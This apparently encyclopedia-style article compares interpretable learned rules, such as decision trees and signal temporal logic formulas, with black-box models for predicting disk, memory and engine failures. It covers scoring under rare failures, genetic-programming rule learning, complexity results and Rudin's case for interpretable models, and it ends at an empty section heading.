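# Interpretable learned rules versus black-box models for fault and failure detection

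## Failure detection and the two kinds of predictor

Failure detection means using measurements from a machine to recognise that it has stopped doing its job or soon will. Factories use vibration and temperature sensors, and data centres use error counts from disks and memory chips. The aim is to replace parts before they break down and halt a production line or destroy data, without discarding too many that would have lasted for years. A program that turns these measurements into warnings is called a failure predictor. Engineers increasingly build predictors with machine learning, using records of machines that failed and machines that did not.

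Learned predictors are either rules or black-box models. A rule is a short logical formula over measured quantities that an engineer can read in full. A black-box model performs a computation too large for a person to follow. Examples are a neural network with many thousands of weights and an ensemble that combines the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. Hamilton and Ali (2025) reviewed five years of industrial research in *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)*. They found that data-driven methods such as deep learning were generally more accurate than systems of expert-written rules, and they listed lack of transparency among the obstacles to using these methods. Some researchers try to get both accuracy and readability by learning rules from the same data as the black boxes, but there is disagreement about how far this succeeds.

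### Faults, errors and failures

A fault is a defect in a component, and a machine can work normally for months despite having one. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Memory Failure Prediction Across CPU Architectures*, examined memory error logs from about 250,000 servers in Huawei's data centres. In their terminology, the fault is the root cause, such as a manufacturing defect, and an error occurs when the fault makes the memory module deliver wrong data. Servers store extra check bits with the data, which the memory controller uses to correct many errors while the server keeps running. An error that the check bits cannot repair can crash the system, and this is the failure that a predictor should forecast.

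Some modules fail without any earlier error in the log. On one Intel server platform, 73% of the modules with uncorrectable errors had shown correctable ones first, compared with only 42% on a more advanced Intel platform. Yu and colleagues left the sudden failures out of their data, so their results describe only failures that followed earlier errors.

With disks, the line between a fault and a failure depends on the operator. The storage company Backblaze has published daily records of its drives since 2013, and it counts a drive as failed when staff remove it because it has stopped working or they expect it to soon. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, point out that Backblaze judges this partly from the same health counters that researchers use as inputs. A predictor trained on these records therefore learns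 something about Backblaze's replacement policy as well as about disks.

Research on the subject mixes several tasks. Detecting a fault means recognising from current readings that a machine is already defective. Predicting a failure means estimating either whether a machine will fail within a fixed period, such as whether a drive will fail within 30 days, or how much life it has left. Detecting an anomaly means finding readings that differ from normal ones, whether or not any harm follows. Anomaly detection is often the only option where operators have no record of failures or replace machines before they fail. Amram, Dunn and colleagues (2021) note in *Interpretable Predictive Maintenance for Hard Drives* that where failure records exist, models that learn from labelled failures tend to be more powerful.

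### Five predictors for the same disks

Nearly every disk drive records measurements of its own health under a scheme named SMART (Self-Monitoring, Analysis and Reporting Technology). They include hours of operation, temperature, and the number of reallocated sectors, which are damaged patches of the disk that the drive has replaced with spare ones. Backblaze's files hold one row per drive per day, with these measurements and a flag for failure. Very different predictors can take such a row as input.

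The oldest failure predictors are thresholds set by hand. Industry relied on them long before it had learned models, and still does. Maintenance crews set a limit for a reading and intervene when the machine crosses it. According to Western Digital, each drive manufacturer defines its own SMART attributes and limits. Backblaze added its own rules. According to its *Hard Drive SMART Stats*, the company scheduled a drive for replacement once its count of uncorrectable read errors rose above zero. A later post, *What SMART Stats Tell Us About Hard Drives*, lists five counters and treats a value above zero on any of them as a reason to investigate. Amer and Long applied this five-counter rule to 504,656 drives. Drives with no warning failed at a rate of 0.40% a year, compared with 16.3% for drives with a warning, but 24% of all failures came without a warning.

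A small decision tree refines the threshold by using a branching series of comparisons, each on one counter, to reach a prediction. Amram and colleagues, at the company Interpretable AI, learned several such trees for a single drive model. The tree for long-term health first checks whether the count of reallocated sectors exceeds 1.5, which means two or more. Below that value, it next uses the disk's spin-up time and seek error rate. Above it, the tree also uses read errors and sectors awaiting reallocation. Another tree estimates the chance of failure within 30 days, with estimates ranging from 3.0% to 62.2%. Each path through a tree is a rule of the form "if this and this, then that risk", and a technician can trace any drive's path by hand.

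Amram and colleagues' trees use one day's readings at a time, whereas a temporal formula can also cover a drive's history. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Early Failure Detection via Machine Learning and Trace Checking-based Monitoring*, learn formulas in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measured signals behave over time. One of their disk formulas is true as long as, at every moment, either the drive has run for fewer than about 28,102 hours or its count of uncorrectable errors has stayed below 19.9 at every reading so far. The alarm is raised when the formula first becomes false, which happens once a drive has run that long (a little over three years) and has shown 20 or more errors at any reading. Later readings can't undo the violation, so the alarm is final. The complete predictor is a pool of such formulas, any one of which can raise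 the alarm.

A gradient-boosted model combines many small decision trees. Training starts from a crude estimate and adds one tree at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain. The final score is the sum of all the trees' outputs. Anyone can read a single tree, but the influence of one counter is spread over hundreds of trees and depends on the values of the other counters. Amer and Long trained such ensembles on monthly SMART records to estimate each drive's chance of failing within 90 days or a year.

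An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its middle layer holds fewer numbers than the input, so the network cannot simply copy the readings and has to exploit regularities among them. An engineer would train it only on healthy drives, where it might learn, for example, how temperature normally varies with workload. For a new drive with readings x₁, …, xₙ, the network produces reconstructions x̂₁, …, x̂ₙ. A large reconstruction error, the sum of the squares (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², triggers an alarm. The method is attractive because it needs no failure records, but an alarm means only that the readings are unusual, and moving a healthy drive to a hotter rack could trigger one.

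All five predictors, including the black boxes, depend on cut-offs. Somebody must decide how high a risk score or a reconstruction error has to be before anyone acts. An engineer can judge whether 20 read errors is a sensible limit, but a limit on reconstruction error has no meaning outside the model, so engineers can set it only by trying it on past data.

### Scoring a predictor

Researchers score a predictor by comparing its alarms with what happened. A true positive (TP) is an alarm for a machine that failed, and a false positive (FP) is an alarm for a healthy machine. A false negative (FN) is a failure without an alarm, and a true negative (TN) is a healthy machine without an alarm. Researchers calculate the usual measures from these counts.

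| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of alarms that are right |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of failures that are caught |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | harmonic mean of precision and recall, low if either is low |
| False alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of healthy machines that trigger an alarm |

Lowering the cut-off catches more failures and raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises a predictor's performance over all possible cut-offs. It is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen failing machine above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

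Failures are rare, which makes some measures misleading. One test set that Brunello and colleagues use, from December 2016, has 23,313 healthy drives and 86 failing ones, or about one failure in 270 drives. A program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.6% of these drives correctly. Backblaze counted a similar proportion of failures in the first quarter of 2026, with 1,030 among 341,263 drives.

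Suppose instead that a predictor catches half the failures, 43 of the 86, with a false alarm rate of 1%. That rate sounds low, but 1% of 23,313 is about 233 healthy drives. Of 276 alarms only 43 are right, a precision of about 0.16, and a technician who trusted them all would pull more than five good drives for each bad one. Now cut the false alarm rate to 0.03% and leave the recall alone. The false alarms drop to about 7 and the precision rises to about 0.86. In general, if a share π of the machines will fail, and the predictor has recall r and false alarm rate f,

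precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

When π is small, the false alarm rate f matters more than recall. On this fleet, one percentage point of recall changes the number of detected failures by less than one drive, while one percentage point of false alarm rate changes the number of false alarms by 233. Brunello and colleagues report a false alarm rate of .00 on these disks, which after rounding could mean anything from no false alarms to about 116, so their precision is more informative. The AUC has a similar weakness, since it compares failing machines with healthy ones pair by pair and does not change when failures become rarer.

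How much precision an operator needs depends on how much harm an alarm can cause. Yu and colleagues calculate this for cloud servers, where the operator responds to an alarm by moving customers' virtual machines to another server. The move itself interrupts a fraction y of those machines, so the net share of interruptions prevented is recall × (1 − y / precision). They set y at 0.1, so a predictor with precision below 0.1 would cause more interruptions than it prevented. With a recall of one half, the two precisions in the disk example would reduce interruptions by about 18% and 44%.

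An alarm must also come early enough to act on. The time between the alarm and the failure is called the lead time. Yu and colleagues use the last five days of logs to predict failures in a 30-day window that opens after a lead time of up to three hours. Studies use different periods, which makes their scores hard to compare. A study that ignores lead time can also make its predictor look better than it is. In Amer and Long's data, for example, 850 drives showed their first SMART warning on the day they failed.

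False alarms are hard to count once a predictor is in service. If a technician replaces a part after an alarm and no failure follows, the log looks the same whether the alarm was right or wrong. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that an alarm is not false just because an intervention prevented the failure, and it recommends judging monitors on missed failures, false alarms, lead time and the cost of intervening together.

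### The public datasets

Much of the published comparison between rules and black boxes rests on a few public datasets.

- Backblaze's disk records cover 512,600 real drives, day by day, from April 2013 to June 2026.
- The Tennessee Eastman Process is a simulation of a fictitious chemical plant, with 52 variables sampled every three minutes in runs with and without a fault.
- C-MAPSS is NASA's simulation of turbofan aircraft engines that run until they fail, with readings from 21 sensors.
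- The Porto metro data, MetroPT, contain pressures, temperatures and motor currents from the air compressors of trains in service.

A good score on one of these datasets does not imply a good score on another, partly because the tasks differ. The Tennessee Eastman runs test whether a predictor can detect a fault already present, while the Backblaze records test whether it can predict a drive's removal. In C-MAPSS every training engine eventually fails, so researchers must decide where healthy operation ends. Brunello and colleagues follow earlier work in treating the first 70% of an engine's life as normal.

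### What is in dispute

*Discovering Rules from Disk Events for Predicting Hard Drive Failures* (Agrawal, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2009) already argued that a disk failure predictor should be both accurate and easy to interpret, and reported readable rules with extremely low false alarm rates on real data. Black-box methods and rule learning have both improved a great deal since then, but three questions are still in dispute. The first is how many more failures an operator would miss, or how many more false alarms it would face, by using a short formula instead of the best available black box. The second is what anyone can prove about a rule before relying on it, and whether any comparable guarantee is possible for a neural network or a large ensemble. The third is whether engineers in practice read the rules, notice when one is wrong and correct it, since a short formula can still mean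 little to the person on shift.

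## How short formulas are learned from failure records

A rule has a structure, such as "either A or B at all times", and constants, such as a limit of 20 errors. A learning program has to find both, and there are too many combinations to try them all. The program therefore needs a score to compare how well imperfect formulas separate failing machines from healthy ones. Signal temporal logic (STL), the language of the temporal disk formula described earlier, has such a score, called robustness.

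### Signal temporal logic and robustness

An STL formula is true or false of a trace, the recorded sequence of measurements from one machine. The smallest formulas compare a measurement with a constant, such as "temperature ≥ 45". "And", "or" and "not" combine these comparisons, and temporal operators apply them over a span of time. "Always" and "eventually" cover readings from a given point onward, while "historically" and "once" cover readings up to that point.

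Robustness is a number that is positive when a formula is true and negative when it is false. Its size measures how far the formula is from switching between true and false. Brunello and colleagues use the standard recursive definition, which calculates a formula's robustness from that of its parts. In the table, ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of formula φ at reading t.

| Formula | True at reading t when | Robustness at reading t |
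|---|---|---|
| x ≥ c | the measurement is at least c | xₜ − c |
| not φ | φ is false | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | both are true | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | at least one is true | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always φ | φ is true now and at every later reading | minimum of ρ(φ, s) over s ≥ t |
| eventually φ | φ is true now or at some later reading | maximum of ρ(φ, s) over s ≥ t |
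| historically φ | φ is true now and at every earlier reading | minimum of ρ(φ, s) over s ≤ t |
| once φ | φ is true now or at some earlier reading | maximum of ρ(φ, s) over s ≤ t |

The comparison x < c is the negation of x ≥ c, so its robustness is c − x. When every part of a formula has to be true, its robustness is the minimum over the parts, because the formula is only as robust as its weakest part. Each temporal operator can also carry a time window. For example, "once within the last seven readings" takes the maximum over those readings only. STL also has the operators "until" and "since". "φ until ψ" requires φ to stay true up to the reading at which ψ becomes true, and "φ since ψ" requires φ to have stayed true since a past reading at which ψ was true.

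*A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data* (Nenzi, Silvetti and colleagues, 2017) points out that robustness measures how much noise a formula can tolerate. If a formula has robustness 3 on some trace, sensor noise that shifts every comparison by less than 3 cannot make it false. Robustness helps a learning program mainly because it changes gradually. Moving a threshold slightly may leave every machine on the same side of it, so the count of correct alarms stays the same, but the margins change and show which direction is better.

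### A disk formula, reading by reading

Written with these operators, Brunello and colleagues' formula about a drive's running time and uncorrectable errors is:

always (hours < 28,101.68 or historically (errors < 19.91))

Suppose that a monitor, the program that checks the formula as readings arrive, receives three readings from a drive about four days apart.

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
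|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 28,000 | 28,100 | 28,200 |
| Errors | 5 | 21 | 21 |
| Robustness of "hours < 28,101.68" | 101.68 | 1.68 | −98.32 |
| Robustness of "errors < 19.91" | 14.91 | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| Robustness of "historically (errors < 19.91)" | 14.91 | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| Robustness of the whole "or" | 101.68 | 1.68 | −1.09 |

At the second reading, the drive is over the error limit but still 1.68 hours short of the age limit, so the "or" is true and the monitor raises no alarm. At the third reading, the drive is 98.32 hours over the age limit and 1.09 errors over the error limit. The "or" takes the larger of the two margins, −1.09, which is negative, so it is false and the monitor raises an alarm. "Always" takes the minimum over all readings, so later readings cannot bring the result back above −1.09.

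The "historically" operator would matter if the error count could fall. It keeps the worst value so far, so a drop back to zero at the third reading would not have prevented the alarm. If the counter only rises, "historically below 19.91" means the same as "below 19.91 now", and an engineer could delete the operator without changing any alarm.

The example also shows a problem with raw measurements. The "or" compares 101.68 hours with 14.91 errors, although 15 uncorrectable errors matter far more for a disk than four days of running time. Brunello and colleagues therefore rescale every signal to run from 0 to 1 before learning. If hours in the training data range from 0 to 50,000 and errors from 0 to 100, the margins at the third reading become about −0.002 for hours and −0.011 for errors, so the "or" now takes its value from the hours. The alarm stays the same because rescaling never changes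 a margin's sign. However, the search is guided by the size of the margins, so without rescaling it would favour whichever signal had the largest numbers. The thresholds in the published formulas are in the original units.

### Evolving a formula

Brunello and colleagues at the University of Udine find their formulas by genetic programming, which repeatedly combines and alters a population of candidate formulas and keeps the best. The program starts from traces labelled as failing or healthy. It adds copies of the failing traces with random noise, five for each disk and 20 for each engine, so that a formula cannot succeed by matching the exact values of one machine. It also starts with a pool of accepted rules, which may be empty or contain rules written by experts.

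The program then generates 500 random candidate formulas and stores each as a tree, with operators at the branching points and measurements or constants at the ends. Each candidate describes bad behaviour, such as "hours ≥ 28,101.68 and once (errors ≥ 19.91)". When the program accepts a candidate, it puts "always not" in front, which turns this example into the disk formula above. The program also assigns each candidate to one failing trace, whose failure it must predict.

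Two goals guide the search. One is to separate the healthy beginning of the failing trace from its end. A good candidate is clearly false at first and becomes clearly true at some reading. Suppose that its robustness over four readings is −0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. If the program splits the trace before the third reading, the candidate is false by at least 0.2 before the split and true by 0.1 at the split. The smaller of these margins, 0.1, is the score. Every other split within the trace gives a negative score, so the program chooses this one. Nobody has to decide in advance when the machine began to fail. The program calculates the best score for the original trace and for each noisy copy, and the lowest of these counts. (It first compresses the margins with a hyperbolic tangent, which gives more weight to differences near zero.)

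The other goal is to avoid false alarms on healthy machines. The program takes a random sample of healthy traces, finds the highest robustness that the candidate reaches at any reading in any of them, and tries to minimize it. A candidate that comes close to a false alarm on a single healthy drive therefore scores badly, even if it is far from one on all the others. For disks, the sample contains two thirds of the healthy drives, and the program draws a new sample every two generations so that the candidates do not adapt to a particular one.

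New candidates come from crossover and mutation. Crossover swaps either randomly chosen branches between two formulas or the failing traces assigned to them. Swapping branches can combine useful conditions from different formulas, such as one on temperature and one on errors. Mutation changes a single formula by replacing an operator, removing part of a branch or altering the constants.

A formula that is good at separation may still raise false alarms, so the program compares candidates on both goals, using a selection method called NSGA-II. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one. NSGA-II first keeps the candidates that no other dominates, then those that only this first group dominates, and continues until the next generation is full. When it must choose within a group, it picks the candidates with the fewest close neighbours to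 preserve variety. Brunello and colleagues apply this selection separately to the candidates for each failing trace, because formulas for easily predicted failures could otherwise displace those for difficult ones.

The evolution stops after 500 generations, or earlier if 100 generations pass without progress. On disks, nearly every run stopped early, so the search had evidently settled, though a better formula may still exist.

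Finally, the program adjusts the constants of the five best candidates for each failing trace, using a numerical method that needs only the score and no derivatives. At most one formula per trace then enters the pool. To qualify, it must correctly separate the original trace and at least 75% of the set formed by that trace and its noisy copies. On disks, its false alarm rate in training also may not exceed 0.005%, which permits no false alarms among the 11,423 healthy training drives.

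The limit for engines is looser, at 0.5% per formula. Any formula in the pool can raise the alarm, so false alarms add up. Ten formulas at this limit could together give false alarms on up to 5% of healthy traces.

### Learning to warn earlier

To get earlier warnings, Brunello and colleagues' program goes through the failing traces several times. At the start of each pass, it deletes every reading in a trace from the earliest alarm given by any formula in the pool onward. The next formula for that trace must rely on the earlier readings that remain. If nothing in them distinguishes the trace from healthy ones, no candidate meets the standards and no formula is added to the pool.

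For example, in one sequence of engine rules, an early rule raises an alarm when the engine's core speed reaches about 8,176.4 rpm while the temperature behind the low-pressure compressor is at least 643.5 degrees Rankine. A later rule drops the temperature condition and sets the speed limit at 8,183.0 rpm. The next raises an alarm if the speed reached 8,175.2 rpm at some point between six and 20 readings ago. The three speed limits differ by less than 8 rpm, or about 0.1%.

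The last rule is meant to warn sooner, so its delay of six readings looks odd. The delay may be there because the first 70% of each engine's life is labelled healthy, and a rule that waits six readings cannot give a false alarm for a speed increase at the very end of that period.

*Monitors that Learn from Failures* (Brunello, Della Monica and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the method and gives a disk example that is easier to interpret. One rule warned when a drive's uncorrectable sectors exceeded 2.59. From the readings before that warning, the program learned a second rule about the number of times the disk head had flown at an unsafe height. This order is plausible because a head at the wrong height can damage the surface and make sectors unreadable. But the search shows only that one sign came before the other in the records, and an engineer would need other evidence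 to conclude that the first caused the second.

The group arrived at repeated passes gradually. *Learning How to Monitor* (Brunello, Della Monica and colleagues, 2020) converted engine readings into symbols that each stood for a range of values, filled in a small set of formula templates, and used a decision tree to select the useful ones. It treated the last 30 seconds before a failure as the failing part of every trace. The 2023 version introduced STL, which allowed numerical thresholds in formulas, and genetic programming, which could choose where to split the trace for each formula. However, its temporal operators looked up to 20 readings ahead, and a monitor had to wait for those readings before giving a verdict. With one reading a day from each disk, this could take almost three weeks.

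*Learning What to Monitor* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2024) solved this problem by allowing only past operators under the leading "always". A program can evaluate these as soon as a reading arrives, and they can refer to the machine's whole history. The 2024 version also checked a formula's false alarm rate before adding it to the pool, whereas the 2023 version added formulas first and removed bad ones later. But the 2024 version used each failing trace only once, so its results depended on the order of the traces. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues suspected that several passes would make the results more stable.

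Several passes require many more evaluations. The 2025 version makes this practical by computing robustness for many formulas and traces at once on a graphics processor. On single traces of varying length, this was roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than the monitoring library that the earlier versions used.

Brunello and colleagues added the changes one at a time to see which ones helped. They tested each version on the C-MAPSS engines, 39 of them failing and 61 healthy.

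| Version | F1 score | Recall | False alarm rate | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fitness goals only | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 14.3 s |
| Also comparisons between two signals | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 15.2 s |
| Also repeated passes, in batches | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 24.1 s |
| Also tuning of constants | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 24.9 s |

Almost all the improvement came with the repeated passes. Tuning the constants left the average F1 score unchanged but made it vary less between runs. Comparisons between signals, such as "valve opening ≥ outflow", did not help on this dataset, probably because they increase the number of possible formulas.

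From the first version to the last, the number of failing engines caught rose from about 27 to about 34, but the number of healthy engines with a false alarm also rose, from fewer than one to about three. The simulated engines all fail from the same cause under the same operating conditions. Repeated passes could help less where failures have many causes or where some failures give no early sign.

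More passes also produce more formulas for an engineer to read. On the simulated chemical plant, the pool of formulas kept growing even though detection was already perfect. The 2023 version compared the alarm histories of its formulas and removed those that duplicated others. The 2025 version has no such step, and the 2025 paper lists removing redundant and outdated formulas as future work.

### Other ways to search

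Nenzi and colleagues divide the task into two searches. A genetic algorithm proposes templates, such as "eventually, between a and b seconds from now, x > k". For each template, an inner search looks for the best values of a, b and k. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and next tries values for which the model predicts a high score or is very uncertain. The score of a formula φ is

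G(φ) = (mean robustness on good traces − mean robustness on bad traces) / (sum of the two standard deviations).

A formula scores well if it puts the two groups far apart compared with the spread within each group. Because the score uses averages, a single unusual machine has little influence on it. The Udine goals use worst cases instead, which suits applications where false alarms are expensive, but one failing drive mislabeled "healthy" can rule out a good formula.

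Nenzi and colleagues also subtract a penalty for length. The Udine score has no such penalty, and the group limits length only by capping the height of a formula's tree at 17, which allows thousands of conditions. The formulas the group has printed are short, but neither of the two goals favours short formulas over long ones.

Other methods build a decision tree whose questions are small STL formulas, such as whether x stayed below 19.8 throughout a certain period. The program chooses the question that best separates good traces from bad ones, divides the traces by the answer, and repeats this in each group. To turn the tree into a formula, it joins the answers along each path with "and", and the paths that lead to the same class with "or".

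Formulas learned by decision trees can be long. Nenzi and colleagues compared a tree method with their own on 2,000 artificial ship tracks. The tree's formula contained nine temporal conditions. Their method's formula, which made no errors, was "x₂ > 22.46 until x₁ ≤ 31.65", with a time window. Part of the difference arose because the tree method could not use "until" as a building block.

Trees grown one question at a time have another weakness. Suppose drives fail when exactly one of two counters is high, and all four combinations of high and low are equally common. Neither counter is informative alone, because half of the drives fail on each side of the first split. A greedy program may therefore stop, although a tree with two levels would be perfect. Optimal tree methods avoid this by judging the tree as a whole. In a typical version, they minimise

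share of drives misclassified + λ × number of leaves,

where λ sets how much accuracy an extra leaf must bring. The disk trees of Amram and colleagues belong to this family. They use static features, meaning a fixed list of numbers for each drive. An analyst can include history by adding features such as "increase in errors over the last 30 days", but has to choose these periods before learning begins.

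*Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification* (2024) applies the same idea to trees with temporal questions. It treats choosing the whole tree as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver can then find the tree that classifies the largest share of the training data correctly. That tree is guaranteed to be the best only among those the formulation allows, and the guarantee does not extend to new machines.

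A more direct approach is to list possible formula structures, starting with the shortest, and fit the constants in each. *Interpretable Classification of Time-Series Data using Efficient Enumerative Techniques* (2019) reports that this gives simpler STL formulas than earlier methods that did not start from a template. Ergurtuna and Aydin Gol (2019), in *An Efficient Formula Synthesis Method with Past Signal Temporal Logic*, found a fast way to fit the constants. They use data in which each reading is labeled normal or abnormal, and look for constants that let the formula catch the most abnormal readings while keeping false alarms below a cap.

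Ergurtuna and Aydin Gol use the fact that raising the threshold p in "x > p" can only remove alarms, whether true or false. With two constants, the search starts with one at its most permissive value and the other at its strictest. If there are too many false alarms, it tightens the first constant by one step. Otherwise, it loosens the second. With 100 possible values for each constant, this takes about 200 evaluations instead of 10,000. They then join the best formulas with "or", because abnormal readings can have several causes. The combined formula works like the Udine pool, and they cap each formula's false alarms for the same reason.

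Exact methods use a constraint solver to search for a formula. Raha, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Efficiently Monitorable Formulas in Metric Temporal Logic*, use a relative of STL in which the signals are yes-or-no statements such as "the brake is on". For a given size n, their program generates constraints that can be satisfied exactly when some formula of that size separates the traces, and the solver's solution describes such a formula. The program tries sizes in increasing order, so the first formula it finds is the smallest that fits. The user can also limit how far ahead in time the formula can refer.

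Their driving example shows why the shortest formula isn't always the best. The shortest formula that fits the collision-free traces requires the car to brake at least once every three seconds, whether or not anything is in the way. A longer formula requires it to brake within one second if an obstacle is too close. The longer formula makes more sense, and a monitor needs to wait only one second to check it.

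Constraint solvers also have difficulty with wrong labels. An exact formula must match the label of every trace, including one from a working disk that staff removed as a precaution and recorded as failed. The formula may need an extra condition just to fit that disk. Some methods therefore accept a fixed share of errors and look for the smallest formula within that limit.

### Why the shortest formula is hard to find

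Most of these methods do not guarantee the best possible formula, and theoretical results on linear temporal logic (LTL) explain why. LTL is an older language with similar temporal operators but only yes-or-no signals. *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (2021), by Fijalkow and Lagarde, considers the problem of deciding whether, for given good and bad traces and a number k, some formula with at most k symbols is true of every good trace and false of every bad one. The paper proves this problem NP-complete for three restricted versions of LTL. A computer can therefore check a proposed formula quickly, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

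Later, *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) proved that the problem is also NP-hard for the full language, by showing how to turn any instance of SAT, the standard hard problem of satisfying a logical formula, into a learning problem. *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (2024) showed that the problem remains hard for many selections of operators, so using fewer operators is not enough to make it easy. Accepting a formula that is nearly the shortest may not help either. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (2023) cites a result on a related task, learning the smallest automaton that fits given examples. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an automaton even within a polynomial factor of the smallest size.

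These theorems are about the worst case and do not imply that learning formulas from disk or engine records is hard. Experiments give a better idea of the practical limits. Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021) note in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* that the number of formulas grows about sevenfold with each additional symbol, so formulas of size 10 outnumber those of size 5 by several thousand to one. On 256 artificial problems, each with 50 to 2,000 traces of at most 15 readings, they tested two existing tools that search formulas in order of size. One tool ran out of time on 85 problems and the other on 36. On the problems that all the tools finished, the formulas had at most seven symbols.

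The disk formula is short enough for an exact search, with only five symbols if each comparison with a threshold counts as one. But the search would also have to choose among 21 disk attributes and find the thresholds, using records from more than 11,000 drives. Searching for an STL formula is harder than searching for an LTL formula because STL thresholds can take any value.

Raha and colleagues' program does not guarantee the shortest formula. It first looks for simple patterns of events in a fixed order, such as "p happens, and at least two readings later q happens", and then combines them with "and" and "or". It saves the best formula so far and keeps looking for a shorter one until time runs out. It reached the time limit on only 13 of the 256 problems and had a usable formula even for those. On the problems that all the tools finished, its formulas averaged 3.21 symbols, compared with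 3.07 for the others.

Genetic programming makes a similar compromise without requiring a perfect fit to the training data. It can handle numerical signals and wrong labels, but a second run with different random choices may produce different rules. In ten runs on the engine data, for example, the F1 score of the Udine method ranged from 0.85 to 0.92. An engineer who finds a strange condition in a learned rule therefore cannot assume that it is needed to fit the data. The engineer can test this easily by running the search again and checking whether the condition returns.

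## The case for replacing black boxes with rules

Finding a short formula that predicts well is usually harder than training a tree ensemble, so an operator needs a reason to prefer the formula. The best-known argument comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). It covers interpretable models in general, including small decision trees and point-scoring systems as well as logical rules. Most of its examples concern courts and hospitals, but Rudin came to the subject through a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid.

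### Rudin's argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some predictions carry high stakes, so a hidden flaw in the model can do serious harm.
2. Where the data are structured and the features are meaningful, a carefully built interpretable model is usually about as accurate as a black box.
3. A post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces after the fact, may not describe what the black box computes.
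4. People can check and correct an interpretable model, and combine it with what they know from elsewhere, much more easily than a black box.
5. Therefore, developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes.

Rudin suggests a policy that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

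The premise about high stakes applies to some failure predictors more than others. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes high-stakes decisions as those where even one false negative or false positive could be too many. Predicting aircraft engine failure fits that description, but predicting the failure of a disk whose contents are also stored on several others does not, so the case for rules in a data centre has to rest more on cost and convenience.

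The New York project supports the premises about accuracy and correction. The team predicted manhole fires and explosions from trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records that went back to the 1880s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls that boosting and other complex methods did not improve on logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. Power engineers could comment on the simple models, and their comments helped the team find errors in the data and refine the problem. Rudin concludes that interpretability can increase accuracy, because people improve the data between one model and the next. However, an operator can also train a black box on the cleaned data.

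Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more computing time and expert work to build, and that some application may require a complete black box, though she had not found such an application. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) also favour interpretable models but are less confident about their accuracy. They write in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* that developers today often face a choice between interpretable models with limited performance and black boxes.

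### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

The theoretical support for the accuracy premise is the Rashomon effect. The statistician Leo Breiman named it after a 1950 film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. In machine learning, it means that many different models fit the same data about equally well. Let L(f) be the loss of model f on the training data, such as the share of cases it gets wrong, and let f* be the model with the lowest loss. For a tolerance θ, the Rashomon set is

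R(θ) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }.

According to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), the tolerance typically corresponds to a 1–3% loss in accuracy.

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) explain why a large Rashomon set should contain simple models. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within distance δ, where distance measures how different two models are as functions. Then every ball of radius δ inside the Rashomon set contains at least one simple model. If 50 of these balls fit without overlapping, the set contains at least 50 simple models. A larger set has room for more balls, and therefore more simple models.

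This argument depends mostly on the assumption that there is always a simple model close to the black box, which is roughly what the two sides dispute. Rudin and colleagues defend it by noting that any boosted ensemble is equivalent to a single, deeper decision tree, and that shallow trees can approximate deep ones. However, the equivalent tree may be far too large to read. Ten one-split trees on ten different counters can produce 1,024 different total scores, and a single tree would need a leaf for each. Whether a tree with seven leaves comes close enough depends on the data.

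Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, suggest a quick test, which is to run several standard methods on the data. If they all score about the same without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large and it is worth searching for a simple model. Rudin and colleagues illustrate this with credit records from the scoring company FICO. Seven methods, including a neural network and boosted trees, had accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%, and the most accurate was an interpretable additive model. A tree with seven leaves, which a program found in 8.1 seconds, reached about 72%.

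The credit data contain similar numbers of good and bad outcomes, unlike most failure data. Because so few disks fail, a tolerance of 1% in accuracy would admit even the simplest possible model, one that never raises an alarm. The argument is therefore useful for disks only if the loss gives enough weight to missed failures. Rudin and colleagues note that software can also collect all the models with a high F1 score, which would exclude a model that never raises an alarm. But similar accuracy across many models is no evidence that many have a similar F1 score.

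### How noise helps simple models

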